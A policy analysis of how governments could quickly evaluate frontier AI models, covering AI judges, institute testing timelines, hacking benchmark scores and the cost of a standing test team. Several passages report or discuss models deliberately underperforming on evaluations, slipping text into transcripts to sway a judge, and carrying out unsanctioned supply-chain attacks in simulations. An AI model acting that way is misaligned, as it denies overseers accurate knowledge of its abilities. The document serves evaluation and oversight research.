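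A small team that uses AI tools can also become dependent on the company whose model it is testing. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. If METR's judge had also come from OpenAI, the company would have influenced both the scoring and the publication. The judge might also refuse to read hacking transcripts. A government can reduce this dependence by keeping at least one judge from another developer and one open-weight model. AISI found that the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 did about as well on its hacking tests as the best private models released four to seven months earlier. That lag is acceptable in a judge that no company can withdraw.

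Sending transcripts to a judge run by a rival of the new model's developer also exposes both the government's secrets and the developer's, because each transcript contains the government's questions and the model's answers. Running an open-weight judge on the team's own processors avoids this, though on a classified network the judge would compete with the model under test for scarce processors.

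The hardest risk to rule out is that a strong model deliberately does poor work when helping to assess itself. It might overlook its own cheating, or write something in a transcript that influences the judge. AISI has studied both deliberate underperformance and whether models would sabotage safety research. The simplest precaution is never to give the new model, or a closely related one, a job that affects its own result. An older judge with a known record is safer, and the team can mix known bad transcripts into its work to check that it still reports them. But a surge team exists because the new model is far more capable than the old ones, so an older judge may not understand the transcripts it reviews. AISI warns that its own mix of judges and manual review may become less effective as models improve.

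### The work that still needs people

Before any test runs, people have to decide what would count as dangerous and which attacker they have in mind. Chemists and biologists have to mark enough answers to calibrate the judge, since its marks on weapons questions mean little until an expert has compared them with their own. People also have to settle the flagged cases and decide what to do when the result depends on a rule, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI still reviews transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, and says the extra checking delays its results.

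AI tools can relieve the junior staff who would otherwise read transcripts all day, but they also produce a steady supply of reports that only a senior engineer or a subject expert can settle. A government planning a surge team around these tools needs fewer people to read transcripts, but it should first work out how many hours its few senior people have available.

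## How quickly have governments assessed new models so far?

The delays in the calculation at the start were invented, but real ones can be worked out from the dates when developers released models and government institutes published results. The longest gap in the table is 36 days. For open-weight models, which everybody gets at once, the gap is a fair guide to how fast the institutes work. For private models, it mostly reflects when the institutes chose to publish, because they usually tested before release.

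| Model | Released or announced | Testers' access | Results published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 | Before release | 19 November 2024 | 28 days |
| OpenAI o1 | 5 December 2024 | Before release | 18 December 2024 | 13 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | Open weights | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Before announcement | 13 April 2026 | 6 days |
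| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | Before release | 23 April 2026 | None |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Open weights | 1 May 2026 | 30 days at most |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Open weights | 17 July 2026 | 31 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Hosted copy, before the weights came out | 23 July 2026 | 7 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Before release | 28 September 2026 | 25 days |

The British and American institutes ran the two 2024 tests together. AISI dates their agreement to share models and staff to 2 April 2024, seven and a half months before the first joint result. CAISI worked alone when it assessed Kimi K2 Thinking.

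### GLM-5.2, with the weights in hand

GLM-5.2 is the best-documented case. Its developer, the Beijing company Z.ai, released it for anyone to download on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July, and published it on 17 July. The full report is dated 8 July but cites Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so it was still being edited on the day it was published.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It stored each parameter in one byte instead of two because Z.ai seemed to do the same for its customers. It then repeated two of Z.ai's tests and reproduced the scores, which made a mistake in the set-up unlikely. For mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai had published, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

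The agent tests ran on Inspect with its standard scaffold, so CAISI had little software to build, but it had to rewrite ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to turn known browser flaws into working attacks. The table shows the average scores in percent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on a browser) | 21.4 | Not run | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
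| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hard capture-the-flag tasks) | 39.3 | About 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

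CAISI used versions of the American models with the developers' outer filters switched off, which ordinary customers can't get. Even its test of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, therefore relied partly on access agreements. A team without such agreements would have compared GLM-5.2 with American models that block some hacking work, making it look closer to the frontier than it was.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about equal in hacking to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of 10 ExploitBench tasks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Anyone running the weights can remove the refusals. The model resisted all 31 publicly known attacks that plant instructions in an agent's emails or documents.

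AISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and published its results about a month after the model's release. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks, which matched CAISI's finding. On AISI's simulated networks, it did only as well as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI thinks it slightly underrated the open models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

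Computing probably took up little of that month. AISI gave the model five attempts at each short task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten attempts at The Last Ones, its simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. These attempts used at most 1.9 billion tokens in total, which the eight-processor server assumed earlier could process in about 26 hours. Staff presumably spent the rest of the month setting up, checking, reading transcripts and writing, and on other work, since nobody had declared an emergency.

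Private companies were quicker. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported security tests by two firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, on 25 June, nine days after the release. The tests show that outsiders can publish useful findings about an open-weight model within days, but both firms were security companies that already had tools and staff, and their tests were much narrower than CAISI's.

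### What private tests added

Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI wrote. GLM-5.2 was 14 points behind Mythos Preview on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 38 points behind on PortBench. Contamination may explain some of the difference between these two gaps, but PortBench is also harder.

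DeepSeek V4 Pro had led to a similar disagreement in the spring. DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models about two months older. CAISI (2026) estimated a lag of about eight months, based on nine tests, including PortBench and a mostly private set of reasoning puzzles. CAISI had committed to the tests beforehand, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

To combine the nine tests, CAISI used a simpler form of the item response method described earlier, in which every question separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On this scale:

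ratio of the odds of success = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

A gap of 460 points means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

A surge team with only public tests could easily have repeated DeepSeek's more favorable estimate. This is the strongest evidence in the record for preparing private tests in advance, because both models were free to download and the testing program was also free.

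### Kimi K3, in a week

Kimi K3 was assessed much faster than GLM-5.2, but also much more narrowly. Moonshot AI launched the model on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights on 27 July. Until then, outside developers couldn't run it themselves (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026).

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, before the model's weights were due to be released. The institutes had evidently tested a copy on someone else's machines, and they ran only selected hacking tests because of how it was hosted. They may have been reluctant to send private test questions to servers that Moonshot could read. The Kimi K3 case therefore shows what two experienced institutes can do in a week with limited access, whereas the GLM-5.2 case shows what a government can do with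 software and computing alone.

The evaluators ran ExploitBench and The Last Ones. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI's own report gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on the same benchmark, so differences of two or three points between reports aren't meaningful. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage of an attack, in which the model runs commands of its choice on the target. The best models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

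The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, has 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it can do it. But that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so it is weak evidence of how often an attacker would succeed. The simulated network also has no defenders, and its designers built in a route for the attacker to find.

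The safeguards didn't stop Kimi K3 from attempting any of this. The institutes called the assessment preliminary. Their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability had a wider margin of error than usual because they based it on ExploitBench alone.

Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. AISI had said it would give Kimi K3 the same tests as GLM-5.2 after the release, but by 26 October it had posted no such results on its blog, which shows how a hurried first assessment can remain the only public one.

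### Private American models

AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, but had done the testing beforehand. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could do a year earlier. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network.

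By May, AISI had received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the new version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. An official relying on the April result would have thought the model could not complete Cooling Tower, the industrial network.

Both institutes tested GPT-5.5 before its launch, and OpenAI published the results in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. OpenAI gave each institute a near-final version and one that refused less often. CAISI's specialists mostly used the near-final version and switched to the other when that one refused. In manual testing, they found only a marginal improvement in hacking over GPT-5.3-Codex, although GPT-5.5 beat previous GPT models on CAISI's automated tests.

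AISI found that GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of expert-level tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, while AISI's May figure for the same model was 3 of 10. Chance could explain the difference, since a model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 38% of the time, and at least three times about 32% of the time.

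In the most recent case, GPT-6 Astra, the British government says AISI tested the model before its public release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September. More than three weeks later, on 28 September, AISI publicly reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

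Neither AISI's post on Mythos Preview nor the GPT-5.5 system card gives the date testers received the model, so outsiders cannot tell how long AISI's assessments took. The figure of less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 is a rare exception, but it measures how long access lasted, not how long a full assessment would have taken.

### Who could test Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave only selected companies and a few government bodies access to Mythos Preview, so in the spring of 2026 some governments could measure a sudden jump in hacking ability while others had to rely on published accounts.

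| Body | Access | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Before the announcement | Its own published results by 13 April |
| CAISI (US) | Yes, with outer filters switched off | Its own scores, which it published with GLM-5.2's in July |
| BSI (Germany's cyber agency) | Talks only | Some understanding of how the model worked |
| Dutch cyber agency | None reported | Little, because it lacked technical details |
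| EU AI Office | Four or five meetings by mid-May, no model | An analysis without tests of its own |
| ENISA (the EU's cyber agency) | None until September, then the later Mythos 5 | No published results by then |

Politico interviewed eight national cyber agencies in Europe, and only the BSI confirmed it was talking to Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The Dutch agency told Politico that the impact of the flaws the model had found was hard to verify without technical details, according to Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic's Spooky AI Party*. Britain's AI minister, by contrast, said the government had already acted on AISI's findings.

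The Decoder largely attributes the difference in access to how prepared each government was, though that explanation may be too simple. It reports that the EU AI Office has more than 125 staff but has struggled to hire specialists, while AISI had tested at least 16 models and recruited well-known researchers from the companies. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* adds that, according to Politico, some AI Office officials thought it was understaffed and lacked the authority to handle a major crisis. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026), suggested that Anthropic might be choosing the best testers and called the AI Office an unknown quantity.

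But Schaefer reports that the White House also opposed giving the model to more people, which would have kept out even a well-prepared European agency. The Commission could not compel Anthropic to hand over the model either, because its powers to evaluate models did not begin until August. In May, OpenAI agreed to share its GPT-5.5-Cyber model with the same AI Office. The office had changed little in a month, so the companies' own policies must have mattered as well.

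The strongest evidence that speed depends on more than experience came in September. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first, although it gave comparable American organisations access, according to the Financial Times report summarised in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI had not become less experienced, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes a government spokesperson saying that it had tested GPT-6 Astra only the week before.

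Anthropic hasn't explained its decision. British officials suspected growing protectionism among American companies. Another possibility is that AISI was still rebuilding its containment after the July incident, though that evidently didn't deter OpenAI.

Preparation therefore seems to have determined what Britain could do with Mythos Preview once it had the model, and perhaps made Anthropic more willing to share it, but it didn't guarantee access. Governments without access might do better to use a prepared partner's results than to copy its institute. Germany signed a joint statement on AI safety with Britain on 30 June, after the BSI's difficulties, but any sharing of results would depend on what the developer allows AISI to disclose.

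### How far the dates can guide a surge team

All of the government results come from standing institutes whose staff knew their tests and had results from older models to compare with. Even with these advantages, CAISI needed 22 days for GLM-5.2. A newly assembled team with the same equipment would probably take longer, at least on its first attempt, but no government has tried this, so nobody knows how much longer. An emergency might shorten the work, since an institute's staff could set aside other work and officials would be less inclined to wait for a polished report.

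The results also say much more about hacking than about anything else.

| Model | Covered in the institutes' published results | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking, software, science, reasoning, mathematics | Chemical and biological weapons |
| Mythos Preview | Hacking | Every other danger |
| GPT-5.5 | Hacking, with some biology and safeguards | Attacks on defended networks |
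| GLM-5.2 | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, safeguards | Whether its sensitive biology answers are correct |
| Kimi K3 | Hacking | Every other danger |

Hacking ability suits quick testing because it is easy to score. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how readily and fully the model answered, but deliberately not how accurately. The test would count a confident wrong answer as dangerous, and testers would need biologists to tell it from a right one.

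None of the quick assessments of open-weight models included a trial with human participants. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers whether models can help people troubleshoot laboratory experiments, draws on two years of testing. If the next sudden jump in model capabilities is in biology, a government should not expect an assessment within a week, the time it took to assess Kimi K3.

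Even in hacking, the ready-made tests are becoming too easy. By May 2026, AISI's short tasks took experts up to 12 hours, and the newer Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest on every attempt, even with a low token cap. Running those tests on a still stronger model would be quick but would show only that it was at least as good as Mythos Preview. OpenAI's models have since beaten AISI's harder networks too.

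The US has also become less open about its assessments. In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited The Wall Street Journal. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. It still published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July, and NIST's page for the centre still featured the GLM-5.2 report in late November. Outsiders can therefore see roughly how long the centre takes to assess a Chinese model, but they have almost no way of finding out how long it takes to assess an American one.

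## Is it worth keeping all this ready, and who should keep it?

An established American institute needed 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, and a team with nothing prepared would need longer. Whether a government should pay every year to shorten that wait depends on how likely an emergency is and what an earlier answer is worth.

### A break-even test

Keeping a team's equipment ready pays for itself if:

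yearly chance of a sudden jump × days saved × value of knowing a day sooner > yearly cost

The figures here are illustrative. If the chance of a jump is 10% a year and being ready saves 55 days (the gap between day 70 and day 15 in the calculation at the start), the expected saving is 0.10 × 55, or 5.5 days a year. At £20 million a year, each day saved must be worth at least £20 million ÷ 5.5, about £3.6 million, to justify the cost. This threshold changes a great deal when one assumption changes.

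| Change to the assumptions | Break-even value of one day |
|---|---|
| None | £3.6 million |
| The yearly chance is 2% | £18.2 million |
| A jump comes every year | £0.4 million |
| Readiness saves only 10 days | £20 million |
| Readiness costs £5 million a year | £0.9 million |
| Experts take three months to arrive, so readiness saves no days | It never pays |

Nobody knows the yearly chance of a jump, partly because it depends on what counts as one. On a loose definition, one came in April 2026, when Mythos Preview did expert hacking tasks that no model could do a year earlier, so 10% may be too low. The value of a day is even harder to estimate. It is roughly the chance that the model is dangerous, times the chance that officials would act on a warning, times the harm they would prevent each day. If one such model in five is dangerous and officials would act half the time, they would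 have to prevent about £36 million of harm a day to break even. A wave of attacks on hospitals or banks could plausibly cost that much, but this is a guess, because no past event is closely comparable.

Some of the days saved are also worth more than others. Under the American executive order, a developer has to wait at most 30 days before sharing a covered model with other partners. A result on day 15 gives officials two weeks to act before then, while results on day 55 and day 70 both come too late. A cheap, partial kit that moved the result from day 70 to day 55 might therefore be worth very little.

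Cost is the easiest part of this decision to estimate. Renting 160 H100 processors all year at the earlier illustrative rate of $3 an hour each would cost about $4.2 million, so most of a £20 million budget would go on people, private tests and containment. A reserved share of a public supercomputer would cost less than renting.

### What Britain and the United States spend

Britain's science department, DSIT, which housed the AI Security Institute (AISI) until July 2026, planned to cut the institute's budget from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million a year for the next four years. The illustrative kit would cost a third of that reduced annual budget. The comparison is rough because the institute also pays for research and has given out more than £15 million in grants.

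The same kit would cost more than twice what Congress gave the American centre for fiscal 2026, which was up to $10 million according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million because it includes a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. By that count, AISI has almost six times the centre's funding, rather than about eight times.

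### Would a permanent institute be enough?

A government with a good institute might not need a separate emergency kit, because the institute's staff already use one every day. The break-even test also leaves out the value of their ordinary work. If a £20 million operation does £15 million worth of useful testing in a normal year, emergency use has to justify only the other £5 million, and the break-even value of a day falls to about £0.9 million.

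The case for adding a reserve to such an institute is less clear. If the institute alone could report in 25 days, spare computing, a second containment system and some trained outsiders might cut this to 15 for £3 million a year. At a 10% yearly chance of a crisis, each day saved would have to be worth £3 million to justify the reserve, almost as much as for a kit built from nothing. But a reserve also covers times when the institute can't work normally. If AI hacking ability had jumped in August 2026, while AISI's riskiest hacking tests were on hold, Britain would have had to respond without its best facility.

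For a government with no institute, the worse risk is buying a kit that nobody uses. Daily use reveals an expired key or a test that has become too easy for the latest models.

### Upkeep and drills

The software, the tests, the computing, the containment, the developer's access and the list of experts all have to work on the day. If each of the six has a 90% chance of working after a year in storage, and they fail independently, the chance that all six work is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. In the worst case, where any failure eliminates the saving, the break-even value of a day rises from £3.6 million to about £6.8 million. If regular checks raised each chance to 98%, the chance that all six work would be about 89%.

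A drill can find these failures with little staff time. Four drills a year, each taking ten people for a week, would use 200 working days, or about one person's working year. The TRAINS specialists in the US government already practise breaking models together, but those sessions don't necessarily rehearse the steps before testing, such as admitting outsiders to the building, raising the limit on an API account and moving other users off a shared machine.

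Major open-weight releases are good occasions for a drill because they come with little warning and the team needs nobody's permission to test the models. The organisers could call the team on the morning of a release, give it the weights and a deadline, and time each stage. The timings would replace the guessed number of days saved in the break-even test with a measured one. The organisers could also compare the team's findings with those that AISI and others publish later. A drill with an open-weight model would not test the agreement with a developer, so the team should sometimes practise with a closed model already on sale, using the same contacts and contract it would use in a crisis.

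### When a quick answer is worse than none

A fast result can also do harm if officials read too much into it. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can establish the least a model can do but not the most, since a model that fails may have been tested with the wrong tools. They cite an early hacking benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% of the flaws in one attempt and all of them in several.

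A short calculation shows how much reassurance a clean result can give. Keep the assumption that one model in five is dangerous, and assume that a quick round of tests catches 60% of dangerous models, a full round catches 90%, and neither raises false alarms. After a clean quick round, the chance that the model is dangerous is still:

(0.20 × 0.40) ÷ (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80) ≈ 9%

After a clean full round, the remaining risk is about 2%. A minister who treated a clean quick result as clearance would be taking nearly four times that risk. Officials can, however, act on a bad result on the first day. Nearly all the value of speed therefore comes from the dangerous models that the quick round catches, which raises the harm that officials must prevent to break even from £36 million to about £61 million a day.

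Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of catastrophe from AI, think that today's methods can't overcome this limit. If the danger is a human attacker, they argue, evaluators need only be better than that attacker at getting results out of the model. Evaluators could manage this against amateurs, especially if they have a version without safeguards and can fine-tune it, as long as nobody steals the weights. A hostile state might well do better than the evaluators. If the danger is a model acting on its own, the model may have abilities that no tester has found, or may fail tests on purpose. Fine-tuning can counter deliberate failure only where people have examples of success to train on, which they lack for attacks that no human has thought of.

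This is a strong objection to announcing that a model is safe after a week, but a much weaker one to preparing, because preparation gives testers more time for elicitation. The damage comes mainly from how officials describe the result. Readers are less likely to mistake "no success in ten attempts with this scaffolding and this token cap" for clearance than "the model can't do this". The team should agree the wording with ministers before the emergency, when nobody is pressing for good news.

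### How Washington divided the work in 2026

The White House took closer control of the testing centre, then called CAISI, in the spring. In about April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre jointly, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Around the same time, the White House removed the centre's director, Collin Burns. He had worked at Anthropic and reportedly lasted four days in the post, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

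The executive order of 2 June then gave the classified hacking benchmark to the NSA and two other agencies. On 9 June Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Gizmodo reported that the pause would last while the administration put the order into effect, and that some officials complained the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

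Transformer reports that CAISI apparently tested one of Anthropic's models just before the export controls of 12 June, but that its findings had little influence on a decision several presidential advisers were fighting over. This is also a problem for the break-even test, because an earlier answer is worth nothing if the people making the decision don't use it.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 30 June. He supported the NSA's part in the work but asked the administration to let the NSA and CAISI work together and to let CAISI publish where possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). CAISI published its assessments of two Chinese models in July, but by November it had stopped publishing again.

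Coordination moved further into the White House in October. President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, which Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes as a four-member team under Jay Clayton that will coordinate federal AI work. About a week later, Reuters reported that three senior officials of the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. ABC News reported that the head of NIST was filling in as the centre's director. The NSA also planned to create five new mission centres, with work to begin in October, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (2026).

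By the end of the year, the NSA led on the secret hacking threshold, while CAISI kept the agreements with developers, the unclassified tests and the work on chemistry, biology and foreign models. To work with both, a surge team would have to deal with at least three sets of White House officials. In June, *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a liberal law institute, had argued that agency cuts and contradictory aims were undermining trust in the government's ability to oversee AI risks.

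### The House bill

Congress has tried to give the centre a firmer footing. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) records that members introduced the bill, H.R. 9363, on 18 June, and that the House science committee advanced it a week later. The vote was 29 to 0, according to the House Science Committee. The text, in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. Several of its terms bear on an emergency:

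- Developers could agree to classified or unclassified tests, covering hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.
- The director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council, and would join any White House process on AI policy.
- The centre could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal hiring rules, at salaries up to the vice president's.
- Nobody could publish what a company shared without its consent, or use it to regulate that company.
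- The centre would have no regulatory power, and would close after five years unless Congress renewed it.

Access to the National Security Council addresses the complaint that nobody had to listen to CAISI. The special hiring would help with speed, though O'Brien and colleagues wanted a reserve of hundreds of people. The bill doesn't require the centre to keep computing capacity, secure premises or a standby team, or to run drills.

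The five-year limit suits a research programme better than a reserve for rare events. If the chance of a jump is 10% a year, the chance of at least one in five years is about 41%. The centre would more likely than not reach its closing date without having faced one, and Congress might conclude that it wasn't needed.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money separately. According to Transformer, the figure comes from a ceiling set by the House's spending committee. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called the sum insufficient, though he said nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. He withdrew an amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to lift the cap on technical experts. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January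 2027.

### Five possible keepers

No American candidate for keeping the kit has all four things the job requires: staff cleared to see secret material, enough distance from the developers and from politics to report bad news, skill in getting the best out of models, and the ability to start within days.

| Keeper | Clearance | Independence | Skills | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Its agreements allow classified testing | Good from developers, weak from the White House | Strong on AI models, but few people | Access already agreed |
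| NSA | Complete | Good from developers, but it judges by its own standard | Strong on hacking | Slow to admit outsiders |
| Federally funded research centres | Cleared staff and secure sites | No money from developers | Defence and cyber work, less proven on frontier models | Adds a step |
| National laboratories | Cleared staff and secure sites | Some have partnerships with AI companies | Strong on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Shared machines with queues |
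| Private evaluators | Usually little | Depend on developers for access | Strong on elicitation and agents | Quick on unclassified work |

Transformer reports that CAISI is widely seen as having some of the best technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the safety documents for their mid-2026 models, credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. That may be because CAISI has a smaller staff, or because its findings stayed inside the government.

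The NSA, by contrast, has the clearances and the hackers, and DiMolfetta reported in August that it had a key role in the voluntary testing programme. But the few outside experts who could help it with biological or chemical dangers would face months of vetting. Some companies may also hesitate to give an unreleased model to an agency whose work includes breaking into computers.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the body that writes the standard should not also judge who meets it. Under its October paper, by Mingyan Liu, NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, which do research for the government under long contracts, as outside assessors. Liu names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a centre that MITRE runs. Their contracts restrict outside work, so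 they don't depend on fees from the companies they would assess. The centres would do the testing and cleared agencies would keep the final decision, much as the government already approves cloud services.

This would let a second group of experts catch a mistake by the NSA. The centres still depend on the Defense Department for money, which would probably affect their willingness to announce an unwelcome result more than their ability to spot errors. Liu concedes that the extra step takes time, but considers the delay manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and secure facilities. In a 30-day window, it would be manageable only if the assessors tested at the same time as the NSA. Someone would also have to show that the centres can get a frontier model to perform at its best, which takes different skills from ordinary defence research.

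National laboratories know the weapons side best and have the largest computers. Some members of the House science committee have discussed moving the testing centre to the Department of Energy, which runs most of the laboratories, or to the State or War Departments, according to Transformer. The argument for moving it is that the Commerce Department exists to promote business, which can conflict with warning people about a product. But a move would take time, and the Energy Department's supercomputing deals with AI companies would weaken the argument for moving the centre there.

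Private evaluators would be the quickest to start, and the DualChem benchmark shows that they can supply tests on a subject the government picks. A separate draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give them a formal role by having CAISI certify independent organisations to audit developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But an organisation that can audit a company's paperwork may not be able to test a model for weapons risks, and a firm that wants another contract from the developer has a reason to be lenient.

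CAISI looks like the best owner, mainly because it already has the agreements that take longest to replace, and these let experts from other agencies join in. The laboratories could lend it machines and weapons specialists, and private evaluators could work for it on standby contracts. The NSA would keep the hacking tests that have to be secret. CAISI's weakness is political, as its loss of two directors in 2026 showed. A government can reduce that risk cheaply by keeping a working copy of the software, private tests and past results at a research centre or laboratory, and by writing each developer agreement so that it passes automatically to whichever office takes over the work.
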